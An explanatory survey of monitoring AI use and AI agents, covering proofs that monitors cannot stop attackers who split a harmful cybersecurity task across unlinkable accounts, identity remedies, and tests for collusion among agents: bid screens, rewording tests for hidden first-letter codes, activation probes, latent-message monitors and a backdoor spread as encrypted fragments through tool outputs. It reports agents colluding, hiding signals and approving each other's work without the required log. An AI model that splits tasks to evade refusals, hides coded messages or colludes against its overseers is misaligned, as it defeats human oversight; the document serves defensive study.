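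A monitor can do better by concentrating its refusals on one part, because the attacker needs every part. Suppose innocent users make 10 requests for the first part, 20 for the second, 30 for the third and 40 for the fourth. Refusing every request for the first part stops the task and turns away 10% of innocent requests. If the monitor may refuse only 1% of innocent requests on average, it can apply this rule with 10% probability, which stops 10% of attacks.

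The paper proves that no monitor can improve on this. If the attacker gets one attempt at each part, the lowest success rate that the defender can guarantee across all the protected tasks is

max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the expected number of innocent requests that the monitor refuses, and D is the number it would refuse if it blocked the least requested part of every task. In the example, B is 1 and D is 10, so the attacker succeeds 90% of the time.

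The trade-off improves if the way innocent requests are grouped by account helps the monitor tell honest users from an attacker. Suppose nearly all innocent requests for part A come from a few firms whose accounts have asked for it for months. The monitor can then refuse the first request for A from any unfamiliar account, which blocks an attacker with a new account and affects few honest users. But if honest users also tend to arrive through new accounts, the monitor would refuse them too.

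The researchers calculated from their own data that when innocent requests came from stable groups, a rule of this kind could stop every attack while refusing about 0.8% of the innocent requests for the same functions. When each innocent user's task came from a new group, the rule had to refuse 17.5% of them to stop every attack. A service that could refuse only 1% of these innocent requests would stop all the attacks in the first case and about 6% in the second. In 800 randomly drawn groupings between these extremes, the rule stopped a median of about 20% of attacks at the same 1% limit.

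Even in the favourable case, everyone refused is a newcomer. If attackers can try repeatedly, most of the remaining protection disappears, even with the ideal defender.

### Testing ten policies

The researchers also built a test from executable, synthetic programming tasks in cybersecurity, which they ran only in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They kept a task only if two commercial models both refused it as a whole, and a local model without safeguards failed at it alone but succeeded once a commercial service had supplied the parts. Of 491 tasks, 262 met these conditions, and 91 of those also had enough matching innocent requests for the main comparison.

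The 91 tasks required 365 operations, each a separate piece of functionality that the team could check by running the code. The team generated 11,393 matched innocent requests for the same operations in harmless settings. They also collected 1.5 million ordinary requests on unrelated topics, mostly from real chat logs.

A usable monitor could refuse at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones. Such limits are set because, as Pramod and colleagues note, a company can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of benign traffic.

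The ten policies were no defence, eight monitors that a company could build, and one privileged monitor that was given the exact operation requested each time. The final tests used 21 of the 91 tasks and 23 others from families new to the monitors. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded the caps. The table shows six policies, with one attempt at each part. "Refused" is the share of matched innocent requests that the policy refused.

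| Policy | Familiar tasks: attacks stopped | Refused | Unfamiliar tasks: attacks stopped | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety classifier that reads one request | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Grouping of similar requests | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 2.4% | 0.6% | 97.5% | 64.7% |
| Comparison with known harmful tasks | 5.6% | 1.4% | 51.4% | 19.0% |
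| Exact knowledge of operations | 100% | 22.3% | 100% | 25.5% |

The privileged monitor in the last row kept one record of the operations it had released to any user, and refused any request that would complete a harmful task. Because it treated all users as a single coalition, it stopped every attack but also refused innocent requests from many unrelated users. When it kept a separate record for each linkable group, it refused no innocent requests, but it failed to stop any attack that used new identities.

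The other monitors failed even when they could recognize what was being requested. Five of the eight scoring methods could distinguish requests for the relevant operations from unrelated ones with an AUROC of about 0.97 to 0.99, but they could rarely distinguish the attacker from innocent people who wanted the same operation. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the unfamiliar tasks, the median ratio between the refusal rates for the attacker and for these innocent people was 1.03.

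This agrees with the theory, but the researchers designed the test to make the roles exchangeable. They rotated which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so that no monitor could succeed by recognising a writing style. The result therefore can't show that real attackers are equally hard to recognise.

The test also put some of the monitors at a disadvantage. Four of them relied on a small language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. The matched innocent requests opened with a long background passage, so in nearly all of them the actual question came after the cutoff. The grouping monitor was an adaptation of the design in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, and its calibrated threshold was so high that it refused nothing. Its score of zero is weak evidence of how the original would perform. The privileged monitor was not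 affected by the cutoff, so its refusal rate of 22% to 26% is better evidence of how hard the task is.

Attacks were easier to stop when few innocent people wanted the same operations. On unfamiliar tasks with one matched innocent request for each attack request, the monitor that kept a running summary stopped about 60% of attacks. With 11.6 innocent requests for each attack request, no monitor within the caps stopped even 1% of them.

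A provider might also question the 1% cap. In one of the tests, matched requests made up only 0.061% of all innocent traffic, so if the privileged monitor refused 25.5% of them, it would refuse less than 0.02% of innocent requests overall. The researchers reject this way of counting because adding unrelated traffic lowers the percentage without helping anyone the monitor refuses. Their objection is fair if the same security engineers keep getting refused, but a provider might accept those refusals if it could offer the engineers another way to get access.

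### Are attackers really unlinkable?

In the theory, an attacker can use identities that the service cannot link, but real attackers often fail to do this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that the company attributes to the AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic says the developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude for training their own models. The answers went to a common destination outside the service, as in the theory, but Anthropic still linked the accounts. It used network addresses, request metadata and other evidence, including payment methods shared by supposedly separate accounts in the DeepSeek campaign. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

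But these campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account, while a task in the experiment had at most six parts. Someone who needs six answers leaves far less evidence. Anthropic also could not report any campaigns it missed.

One commercial proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation campaigns' requests with those of unrelated customers. Even if Anthropic had linked all the network's accounts, it would still have had to separate the distillers from the other customers.

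According to the paper that presents the proof, public data don't show who combines answers outside a service or which accounts belong together. The paper's experiment therefore can't estimate how often attackers meet its assumptions. It also covers only synthetic programming tasks, and the commercial models it used may have changed since.

### Remedies outside the proof

The proof covers everything a service can compute from its existing records. A provider can get around this limit by obtaining independent evidence, making new identities harder to create, or restricting what people can do with the answers. All of these burden honest users.

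Verified identity lets a service connect one person's requests across accounts. OpenAI requires it for Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants undergo a government ID check. This reduces their privacy, because the provider can connect sensitive questions to a real name.

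It also excludes some people. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, rejects applicants under 18, and does not offer the programme in every region. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI removed some approved users' access because of its own technical error and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

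A verified identity may conceal several people. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's ID check for its programming interface verified organisations, not their individual users. People can also buy verified accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop advertising TikTok accounts that had passed China's real-name check. If three verified people secretly share their answers, they still look like three unconnected customers to the service.

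Personhood credentials could reduce the loss of privacy. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose them in *Personhood credentials* (2024) as a way to distinguish real people online. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of their design, explains that an issuer first checks evidence of someone's identity. The holder can then show that they have a valid credential by using a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it.

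To help a monitor, the credential would also have to give each person the same pseudonym each time they returned to a service. The service could then link their requests without learning their name, although a long history of requests might still reveal who they are. Another question is whom to trust to issue the credentials. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020) describes a trilemma between limiting each person to one identity, protecting privacy, and letting people create identities without a central authority. Credentials for AI agents would need a different basis because, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out, anyone can duplicate an agent's capabilities at almost no cost.

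A provider can instead make new identities expensive, for instance by charging a deposit or requiring a phone number. Phone numbers are a weak barrier in many countries. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that a text-message verification for a fake account cost an average of $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025. At those prices, 24,000 accounts would cost about $6,200 in the US and $118,000 in Japan, but six would cost less than $30 even in Japan. A fee high enough to deter someone who needs only six accounts would also deter many students and people in poorer countries. The price in Japan is high partly because of a photo-ID rule, which also reduces privacy.

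Scoped authorisation permits particular work. Under Daybreak, an organisation using OpenAI's programming interface enables access for a named project, and its requests must concern systems it owns or has permission to test. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires separate approval and a registered network address. If part B is available only to approved projects, an attacker can't get it through an anonymous account. But applicants have to reveal what they are working on, and a hobbyist or independent researcher may have no organisation to vouch for them. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because fraudsters exploited these routes most often, so honest applicants face stricter checks too.

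The provider can also control how people use the answers. It could run the code in its own sandbox instead of handing it over, so anyone combining A, B and C would have to do it where the provider could watch. But customers could not then run the code on their own machines, and the provider would see more of their confidential work. Checking answers before releasing them also makes everyone wait longer.

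This kind of control is less useful for plain text, which anyone can copy. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards to make answers less useful for training rival models without making them worse for legitimate customers, but it reports no results. Control is easier for developers that run their own agents, because they can often see where the agents' outputs go.

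## How copies of one AI model differ from a network of accounts

Strangers seldom act identically, but two instances of the same AI model often do when given the same task. Similar behavior can therefore be much weaker evidence of collusion among a developer's own agents than of coordination among a platform's users.

Suppose, for illustration, that coordinated pairs make the same choice 90% of the time. Two strangers acting independently might match 0.1% of the time, so a match would be 900 times as likely if they were coordinating. Two copies of a model might match 60% of the time even when acting independently, so coordination would make a match only 1.5 times as likely.

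An investigator could try to make up for this by observing more choices. If the choices are independent, 17 matches in a row would be about as strong as the single match between strangers. But a coordinated pair fails to match 10% of the time and an uncoordinated pair 40% of the time, so each mismatch is four times as likely without coordination and cancels more than three matches. For a pair that really is coordinated, the investigator would need about 30 choices on average to get evidence that strong.

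### How alike models are

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models only on questions both got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models that guessed among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random guessing. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or underlying architecture, and between more accurate models.

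Guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of the agreement may come from the questions rather than from anything the models share.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used all the questions and corrected for accuracy. Their measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

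where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65%, of the questions. If these two agree on 80%, the measure is about 0.42. (The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.) Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

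The same study found that models grading other models' answers gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. A copy of the suspect model used as a monitor may therefore overlook the same faults. Idowu and colleagues recommend mixing agents built on different models, because copies of one model settle more easily on the same choice. But the evidence that different models share mistakes suggests that mixing will help less than hoped, especially among the most capable models.

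Neither of these studies compared copies of a single model. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked each model 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and used embeddings to compare the answers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same question exceeded 0.8, while random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same question share a topic and format, so they look alike even when the ideas differ. In their tests, 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8. Pairs of answers to the same question in Jiang's data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

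Schaeffer's group also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a glacier in 2.9%. Two answers drawn at random would both mention a river about 65% of the time and both mention a glacier less than 0.1% of the time. Platforms give rare links more weight, and a developer can likewise give more weight to rare choices that its agents share. However, the developer has to measure rarity among the model's own answers, because a phrase or file name that few people would choose may be the model's most common choice.

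Copies may also match without intending to. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave language models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told just to pick an answer, the models matched each other more often than the people did. When told to match an unseen partner, people largely closed the gap, and they did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions. Trying to coordinate therefore changed the models' behaviour less than the people's, which leaves a smaller difference for a detector to pick up. Models from the same family matched each other more often than models in a mixed group did.

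### Running the instances in isolation

Platforms have to estimate chance similarity from their records, for example by shuffling them. A developer can measure it by giving the same task to several instances that have no contact with each other. The share of pairs that match is

the sum, over all choices, of m(m − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of instances and m is the number that made a particular choice. If seven of ten isolated instances fix a bug in one way and three in another, the matching rate is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9), or about 53%.

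The developer then lets instances interact and checks whether contact changes what they do. If the matching rate stays near 53%, contact explains little of their similarity. If it rises to 90% over many tasks, contact probably made a difference. The developer also needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Denamganaï measures this by running the same prompt twice and comparing the two sets of replies, then subtracts the difference.

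A higher matching rate among agents in contact doesn't prove collusion. Engineers who talk to each other also adopt common methods, and developers often connect agents so that they will do the same. Comparing matching rates is more useful for choices that contact shouldn't affect, such as whether an agent approves faulty code.

The isolation baseline can also hide a problem that all the copies share. Suppose every copy tends to approve poor work when another copy wrote it. The copies can do this without exchanging messages, and they would approve as much poor work in isolation as together. The developer would find this only by checking the work against an independent standard. Idowu and colleagues point out that nobody may know what properly competitive behaviour looks like in new applications, so such a standard may not exist there. They also recommend random audits, because agents may learn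 to behave well when they expect scrutiny.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network on which ten agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary agents. All 50 ran on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. In one version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In a second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they also met regularly to agree on a strategy.

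| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of their posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that came from the campaign | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |

The campaign agents' posts were already very similar when the agents knew only their goal. The model alone can't explain this, because the ordinary agents ran on it too. The campaign agents' shared instructions are a more likely cause. Comparing posts would have exposed the campaign in every setting, but it would have revealed little about whether its members knew about each other. Their choice of whom to repost was better evidence of that.

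The agents that knew only their goal could still see and repost each other's messages, so the simulation measures the effect of knowing one's teammates, not the effect of contact. The researchers ran each setting only three times.

### Identity, infrastructure and timing

Platforms work hard to prove that accounts are under common control, but a developer's own instances all are, so common control is not evidence of wrongdoing among them. The developer may instead find it hard to decide what to do about an instance that has colluded. Shutting it down achieves little if the other copies would have acted the same way in its place. According to Idowu and colleagues, an audit may also find a collusive outcome without showing which agent, component or training decision caused it.

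Shared infrastructure is also a weaker clue among AI instances than among accounts on a platform, because a developer's instances routinely share servers, tools, passwords and software libraries. The developer should still investigate unusual sharing, such as two instances with unrelated tasks repeatedly opening the same obscure temporary file.

Timing needs a similar adjustment, because ten instances that start work in the same second probably got their jobs from one scheduler. The developer can correct for this with the scheduler's records. The order of events may be more useful than simultaneous starts. If one instance writes a file, and another reads it and then changes its plan, the developer can rerun the second instance without the file to see whether the plan still changes.

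### What a developer can and cannot see

A developer that has saved its agents' prompts can roughly test what would have happened without a particular message by deleting it from a prompt and giving the edited prompt to a fresh copy of the model. Platforms can't rerun a campaign this way. The developer can also give each instance a separate identity and log messages, tool use, and every read and write of shared memory.

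Another advantage is access to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. In the simulated campaign, some agents wrote that they were reposting a message to support a teammate. A platform would have seen only the repost. But these agents had no reason to hide their cooperation, and agents with a reason to hide it might leave it out of their chain of thought.

A developer with complete logs could tell who receives and combines the answers, which a provider can't do when it can't link accounts. But the developer knows the access coalition only if it logs every channel, including those that nobody designed as channels. For example, *PROVE* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents turned a package repository into a message board. The logs must also show who read each file, because a list of authors doesn't show where the information went.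 If the agents belong to several organisations, there may be no organisation with access to all the logs.

Developers also have few past cases to learn from. Researchers who study coordinated accounts can test their methods on 26 labelled campaigns from Twitter, while the known cases of AI collusion are fewer and more varied. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) cites studies in which collusion arose without instructions among agents trained against an overseer, trading agents, and agents that reviewed each other's work. To get more examples, researchers often instruct agents to collude, but a detector trained on these examples may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the collusion. New models may also have different habits, so a developer would have to measure each model's isolation baseline again.

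### Sabotage that looks like a mistake

Divided-task abuse usually has a recognisable harmful result, such as a working program for breaking into a network. A provider can list such results and check whether a set of requests leads to one of them. But sabotage can consist of a common programming error, a missing test or a lenient review, which honest agents and people also produce. There may also be no malicious user to find, since the user may be the victim.

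*PROVE* describes an experiment in which two agents check each other's work over ten episodes. An agent may accept the other's work only after reading the complete work log. But each log runs to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only a thousand, so they must always reject. After some episodes, they begin to accept each other's work anyway. Each approval looks routine to anyone who doesn't know that the complete log never arrived, and a monitor that starts afresh with every episode could not detect the change in the agents' behaviour.

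The people who approve agents' actions may also see too little. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe an approval screen that shows one agent's general intention but not that a second agent will use a payment system and a third will change a financial database. Someone could therefore approve the whole sequence of actions without seeing all of it. This threat is hypothetical and comes from a list drafted with the help of generative AI.

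### Choosing what to monitor

A developer can monitor one session, one instance, a whole project or the code that the agents share. Suppose three instances make these changes to a software project several days apart:

- Instance A lets the tests skip the check that a software update has a valid signature, which makes them run faster.
- Instance B tidies up by merging the test settings with those of the live system.
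- Instance C removes a warning that has been filling the logs.

The live system now installs unsigned updates without any warning, so an attacker could supply a malicious one. Each change had a sensible reason, and the result could come from sabotage or carelessness.

| What the developer monitors | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The session | One reasonable change | The other changes |
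| The instance | Everything that A did, perhaps over several sessions | What B and C did |
| The project | All three changes, among many others | Effects on other projects that use the same code |
| The shared code | A live system that accepts unsigned updates | Who caused the fault, and why |

Monitoring the whole project isn't enough by itself, because a project with 200 changes contains 1,313,400 possible groups of three, far too many for a language model to read side by side. The changes in some groups will also combine badly by accident.

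The developer can instead start from the failure it must prevent. After every change, it could run a test that tries to install an unsigned update on a copy of the live system. The test would expose the fault as soon as B merged the settings, without anyone having to recognise a plan. The damaged function connects three changes that look unrelated, much as a shared sales page can connect the accounts in a campaign.

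Such tests catch only the failures that someone anticipated. They also run after a change, so the developer still needs a session monitor to stop an agent that is about to do something obviously harmful. But the shared code is the best place to start looking for sabotage spread over several steps, because the damage has to appear there even if every agent involved has shut down. The project's history can then help explain how the damage occurred.

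Once the test fails, the developer can trace the fault to A and B and apply the isolation baseline. For example, it could give B's original task to 100 fresh instances that can't see anything A wrote. If 40 of them merge the settings the same way, B was probably following a common tendency of the model. If none do, and the logs show that B had read a note from A, the developer has good reason to investigate. This still wouldn't be proof, because zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a company running thousands of instances will see events that rare quite often.

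## Tests for collusion between AI agents

A developer who suspects collusion often has no definite fault to trace, such as a live system that accepts unsigned updates. Prices may be rather high, or a committee of agents may have voted for a poor option, and the developer has to work out whether the agents arranged it. Researchers have looked for evidence of collusion in the outcomes that agents reach, the messages they send, the activity inside the models and the sequence of steps in a run.

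### Outcomes

Competition authorities look for cartels using screens, which are statistics that tend to look unusual when firms collude. Idowu and colleagues report that electricity regulators routinely check whether prices bunch together (price compression) and whether producers coordinate to withhold capacity. In public procurement, some screens test for rotation, where bidders take turns winning.

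One simple measure of price compression is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean. If four firms work out their own costs for a building contract and bid 90, 100, 115 and 135, the coefficient is about 0.15. If they have instead agreed that one will win at 118, and the others deliberately bid higher, at 120, 121 and 121, it is about 0.01.

Honest bidders can hide such a cartel. If two honest firms join and bid 130 and 150, the coefficient for all six bids rises to about 0.09, which looks much less suspicious. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Wallimann and colleagues, who calculated screens for subgroups of bidders and could still detect cartels that included only some of the bidders.

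Screens need only the bids, so a developer could easily apply them to every market where its agents trade. But copies of one model may bid alike without colluding, so the developer would have to compare the coefficient with an isolation baseline. An unusual result doesn't show how the agents coordinated, and competition authorities treat such results as a reason to start an audit.

Many agents work on shared tasks that involve no prices. On these tasks, researchers can measure regret, which is the value of the best available outcome minus the value of the outcome the agents reached. Colosseum, a 2026 framework by Nakamura and colleagues for auditing collusion, uses regret metrics, according to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*.

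In a hypothetical task, agents A, B and C must agree on one of four plans, each worth a certain amount to the people they work for:

| Plan | A | B | C | Total | Group regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

If A and B collude to get plan 2 adopted instead of plan 1, they gain 1 each, C loses 4, and the group's regret is 2. An honest mistake that led to plan 3 would cause more regret, so a developer who measured only group regret would judge the mistake to be worse than the collusion. Plan 4 takes everything from C but causes no group regret, because the total is as high as it can be. The developer therefore also has to look at who gained and who lost.

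It would also help to know how much regret arises without collusion. Suppose average regret is 0.5 when A and B have no private channel and 1.7 when they have one. The channel then appears to account for 1.2 of the 1.7. This comparison is possible in a designed game, where researchers know the value of every outcome. A company rarely knows the best possible result of a software project, so it can't calculate how far its agents fell short.

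### Messages

When two agents share a code, a monitor that reads their messages may find nothing suspicious, so Denamganaï examines how the recipient behaves. If the first letter of a message carries the code, rewording the message to change that letter but keep the meaning should change the behaviour of the intended partner, who knows the code, but not that of an outsider, who reacts only to the plain meaning.

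The test uses logs and takes four steps:

1. Take a prompt that the partner received during the run, including the speaker's message.
2. Have a language model reword the message while keeping its meaning.
3. Give both versions several times to fresh copies of the partner, and record how often they raise, hold, lower or withdraw their price.
4. Do the same with an outsider, a copy of the same model that gets the partner's role and the public history but not its private instructions, memory or notes.

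For the partner and the outsider separately, the analyst then calculates

½ × the sum, over all actions, of |share of replies to the original − share of replies to the rewording|.

Suppose the partner holds its price in 80% of replies to the original and lowers it in 20%. After the rewording, it holds in 30% and lowers in 70%. The distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. If the outsider's distance is 0.05, the gap is 0.45. Denamganaï calls this gap Partner-Outsider Positive Listening, or PoPLi. The published figures also subtract the chance variation described earlier.

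Denamganaï tried the test in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers. A script wrote one seller's messages, and in the markets with a code, the first letter of each message signaled whether a second seller should hold or lower its price. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model that saw only the messages, also judged whether each market contained collusion. Each of the five conditions had ten markets. The table divides the last condition into hours when the scripted seller's plain words agreed with the code and hours when they contradicted it.

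| Condition | PoPLi (95% interval) | Markets flagged from the speaker's messages | Markets flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 | 9 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 | 10 |
| Shared bonus, speaker states its intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 | 10 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 | 6 |
| Code and stated intention, in agreement | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 | 9 |
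| Code and stated intention, in conflict | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 | 9 |

PoPLi was high whenever there was a code and close to zero otherwise. The monitor could not tell the conditions apart. It flagged nothing when given only the speaker's messages. When given everyone's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets without planted collusion, because the other sellers talked openly about price floors. Some of those nine flags may be correct, since sellers who discuss price floors with their competitors could be openly colluding without instructions from researchers.

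In the first experiment, the partner's private notes mentioned the code in all 40 hours sampled from the code-only markets. A developer with access to those notes could have found the code by reading them, so the test would be more useful for agents that leave the code out of their notes. The test also takes many model runs. In the later markets, Denamganaï collected 7,360 replies to examine 160 hours of trading, or 46 for each hour.

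The test missed the sellers who shared a bonus and sent neutral messages, since they used no code. It would also miss a code based on meaning, such as mentioning the weather to signal a price cut, because a faithful rewording would still mention the weather.

A convention that both agents learned in training is another problem, because the outsider is a copy of the partner's model and would know the convention too, which would shrink the gap. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider built on another company's model. If the gap were larger with that outsider, the convention would probably be part of what the copies share.

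A developer could also reword every message before delivering it, which would destroy a first-letter code. Denamganaï cites experiments by Roger and Greenblatt in which rewording limited their encoding schemes to about three bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text. But the sellers' code needed only one bit per message, enough to choose between holding and lowering the price.

### Activity inside the model

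As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. These may differ between a colluding agent and an honest one even if both write the same kind of message. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect this difference from the activations.

The probe's training data came from 50 scenarios in which four agents discussed a decision and voted on it. Each scenario had an honest run and a run in which two agents first used a private channel to plan how to steer the vote. The probe learned to give higher scores to agents whose activations more closely resembled a colluder's.

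The researchers then compared several ways of combining the four scores. One takes the highest score. Another, called Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1, the highest is 2.1 and the split is 1.95 − 0.05, or 1.90. If only one agent stands out, with scores of 2.1, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, the highest score is the same but the split falls to 1.15. The split is therefore better at picking out a pair, but it requires the analyst to know how many agents are colluding. A third method ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are.

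The team tested the detectors on four open-weight models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect. In one test, agents played blackjack. A card counter hid the running count in ordinary table talk, and a partner used it to decide how much to bet. The agents invented a new code for each of 20 games. The probe was trained only on the committees, but it still reached an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00 with the best way of combining the evidence for each model. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and a few examples from the committees, caught 11 of the 20 colluding games.

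The detectors did worse on a second test with six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best method caught 38% of the collusion.

That test had only 36 honest runs and the blackjack test had 20, so a 1% false alarm rate in practice means no false alarms. Zero false alarms in 36 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, and zero in 20 runs with a rate of up to about 14%. The best method also varied between models and tasks, so a developer facing a new case would have to choose a method without knowing which would work best.

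In all these tests, the researchers had told the agents to collude, and the probe may partly have detected that instruction. The team therefore also used the experiment described earlier, in which two agents start to approve each other's work without receiving the full work log. At least one agent wrongly approved work in 229 of 480 rounds. The best of the five methods reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three were no better than guessing. The agents put any collusive reasoning into words in only two of the 229 rounds, so reading their explanations would have helped even less.

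The researchers don't know whether these agents colluded deliberately or showed poor judgement. The low scores could mean the probe fails on collusion that arises without instructions, or that there was little collusion to find.

A monitor can combine evidence from several interactions, because a single one often isn't enough to meet a strict threshold. It starts with a score of 1 and, after each interaction, multiplies the score by a number whose expected value is at most 1 if the agents are honest, whatever happened earlier. By Ville's inequality, a result from probability theory, the chance that an honest group's score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the risk of a false alarm to 1%, the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 100. If collusion multiplies the score by 1.5 each time, the score passes 100 after 12 interactions.

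Unlike the CUSUM total described earlier, this method limits the risk of a false alarm however long the monitor runs. But the limit holds only if the developer knows how honest agents score in the current situation, and those scores may shift when agents get a new kind of task. The team has not yet tested the method on a large scale.

### Communication without words

Agents can also bypass text entirely by passing one agent's hidden state, a long list of numbers, directly into another's input. The transcript then shows only what the agents do. Efficiency gives developers a reason to allow this. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that worked this way and reportedly ran three to seven times faster than agents that communicated in text, while using 50% to 80% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

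Kaur's team built a monitor that learns what ordinary hidden messages look like, without examples of attacks. It makes three checks in order:

- **Is the message unusual?** For each number in the message, the monitor subtracts the usual average, divides by the usual standard deviation and squares the result. It then averages these squares.
- **Does the message change what the recipient does?** The monitor compares the recipient's decision with the same decision when the message is blocked or replaced by an ordinary one.
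- **Does the message contain unfamiliar features?** A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the message with a small number of active features, looks for ones that are rare or absent in ordinary messages. This check mainly helps an investigator interpret an alert.

The team tested the monitor in auctions where a cartel tried to keep bids low. If a bidder would bid 120 on average with the message blocked and 108 with it delivered, the second check scores a harmful shift of 12, then adds a measure of any other change in the bid probabilities. The table gives the AUROC of the full monitor and of the first two checks alone.

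| Test | Full monitor | Unusual message | Effect on recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender and recipient use the same model | 0.993 | 0.758 | 0.814 |
| Sender and recipient use different models | 0.854 | 0.628 | 0.734 |
| Markets with 25 to 100 bidders, all using the same model | 0.917 to 1.000 | 0.500 to 0.667 | 1.000 |

The first two rows also count detecting plain-text collusion as a success for the monitor, so they don't measure how well it detects hidden messages alone. In the larger markets, which do measure this, the effect on the recipient separated the cases perfectly, while the first check was sometimes no better than guessing. The full monitor's lowest result, 0.917, came from a market with 25 bidders and only two test groups of four decisions each.

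The second check worked well partly because the researchers reran every decision under the same circumstances but with the message blocked, and gave the monitor the result. A platform would have to run these comparisons itself. It would also need to know which changes are harmful, because useful messages affect decisions too. In the auction, harm meant lower bids, but a message that makes a programmer agent change its code could be sabotage or good advice.

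The monitor also checked only messages scheduled between known cartel members, so it didn't have to find the cartel. In the market with 100 bidders, there are 9,900 ways to choose a sender and a recipient, but the monitor checked just 10 or 20 messages, which Kaur's team presents as a small workload. A platform that didn't know the members would have to check honest bidders' messages too, and the test doesn't measure how many of those the monitor would flag.

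The attack was artificial too. The researchers calculated a hidden message that made low bids more likely, inserted it, and told the recipient to work out the sender's strategic intent. The models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The results show that a platform can detect a strong, planted signal when it has the right comparison. Detecting such a signal is much easier than finding a code the agents have developed themselves.

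### Sequences of steps

Some harmful plans leave a trace in each of several steps, and the steps are dangerous in combination. Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied such an attack in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. An attacker controls some of the tools that a team of agents uses. Each time an agent calls one of these tools, the tool returns the correct answer with an encrypted fragment of a harmful program attached. After the agents finish, another program the attacker controls collects four fragments from their memory, decrypts them and runs the result.

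This attack resembles a task that an outsider has divided among a team of agents. The agents are not colluding, since they carry the fragments without knowing what they are. But a monitor of colluding agents would face a similar problem if each agent contributed a small part of the harm.

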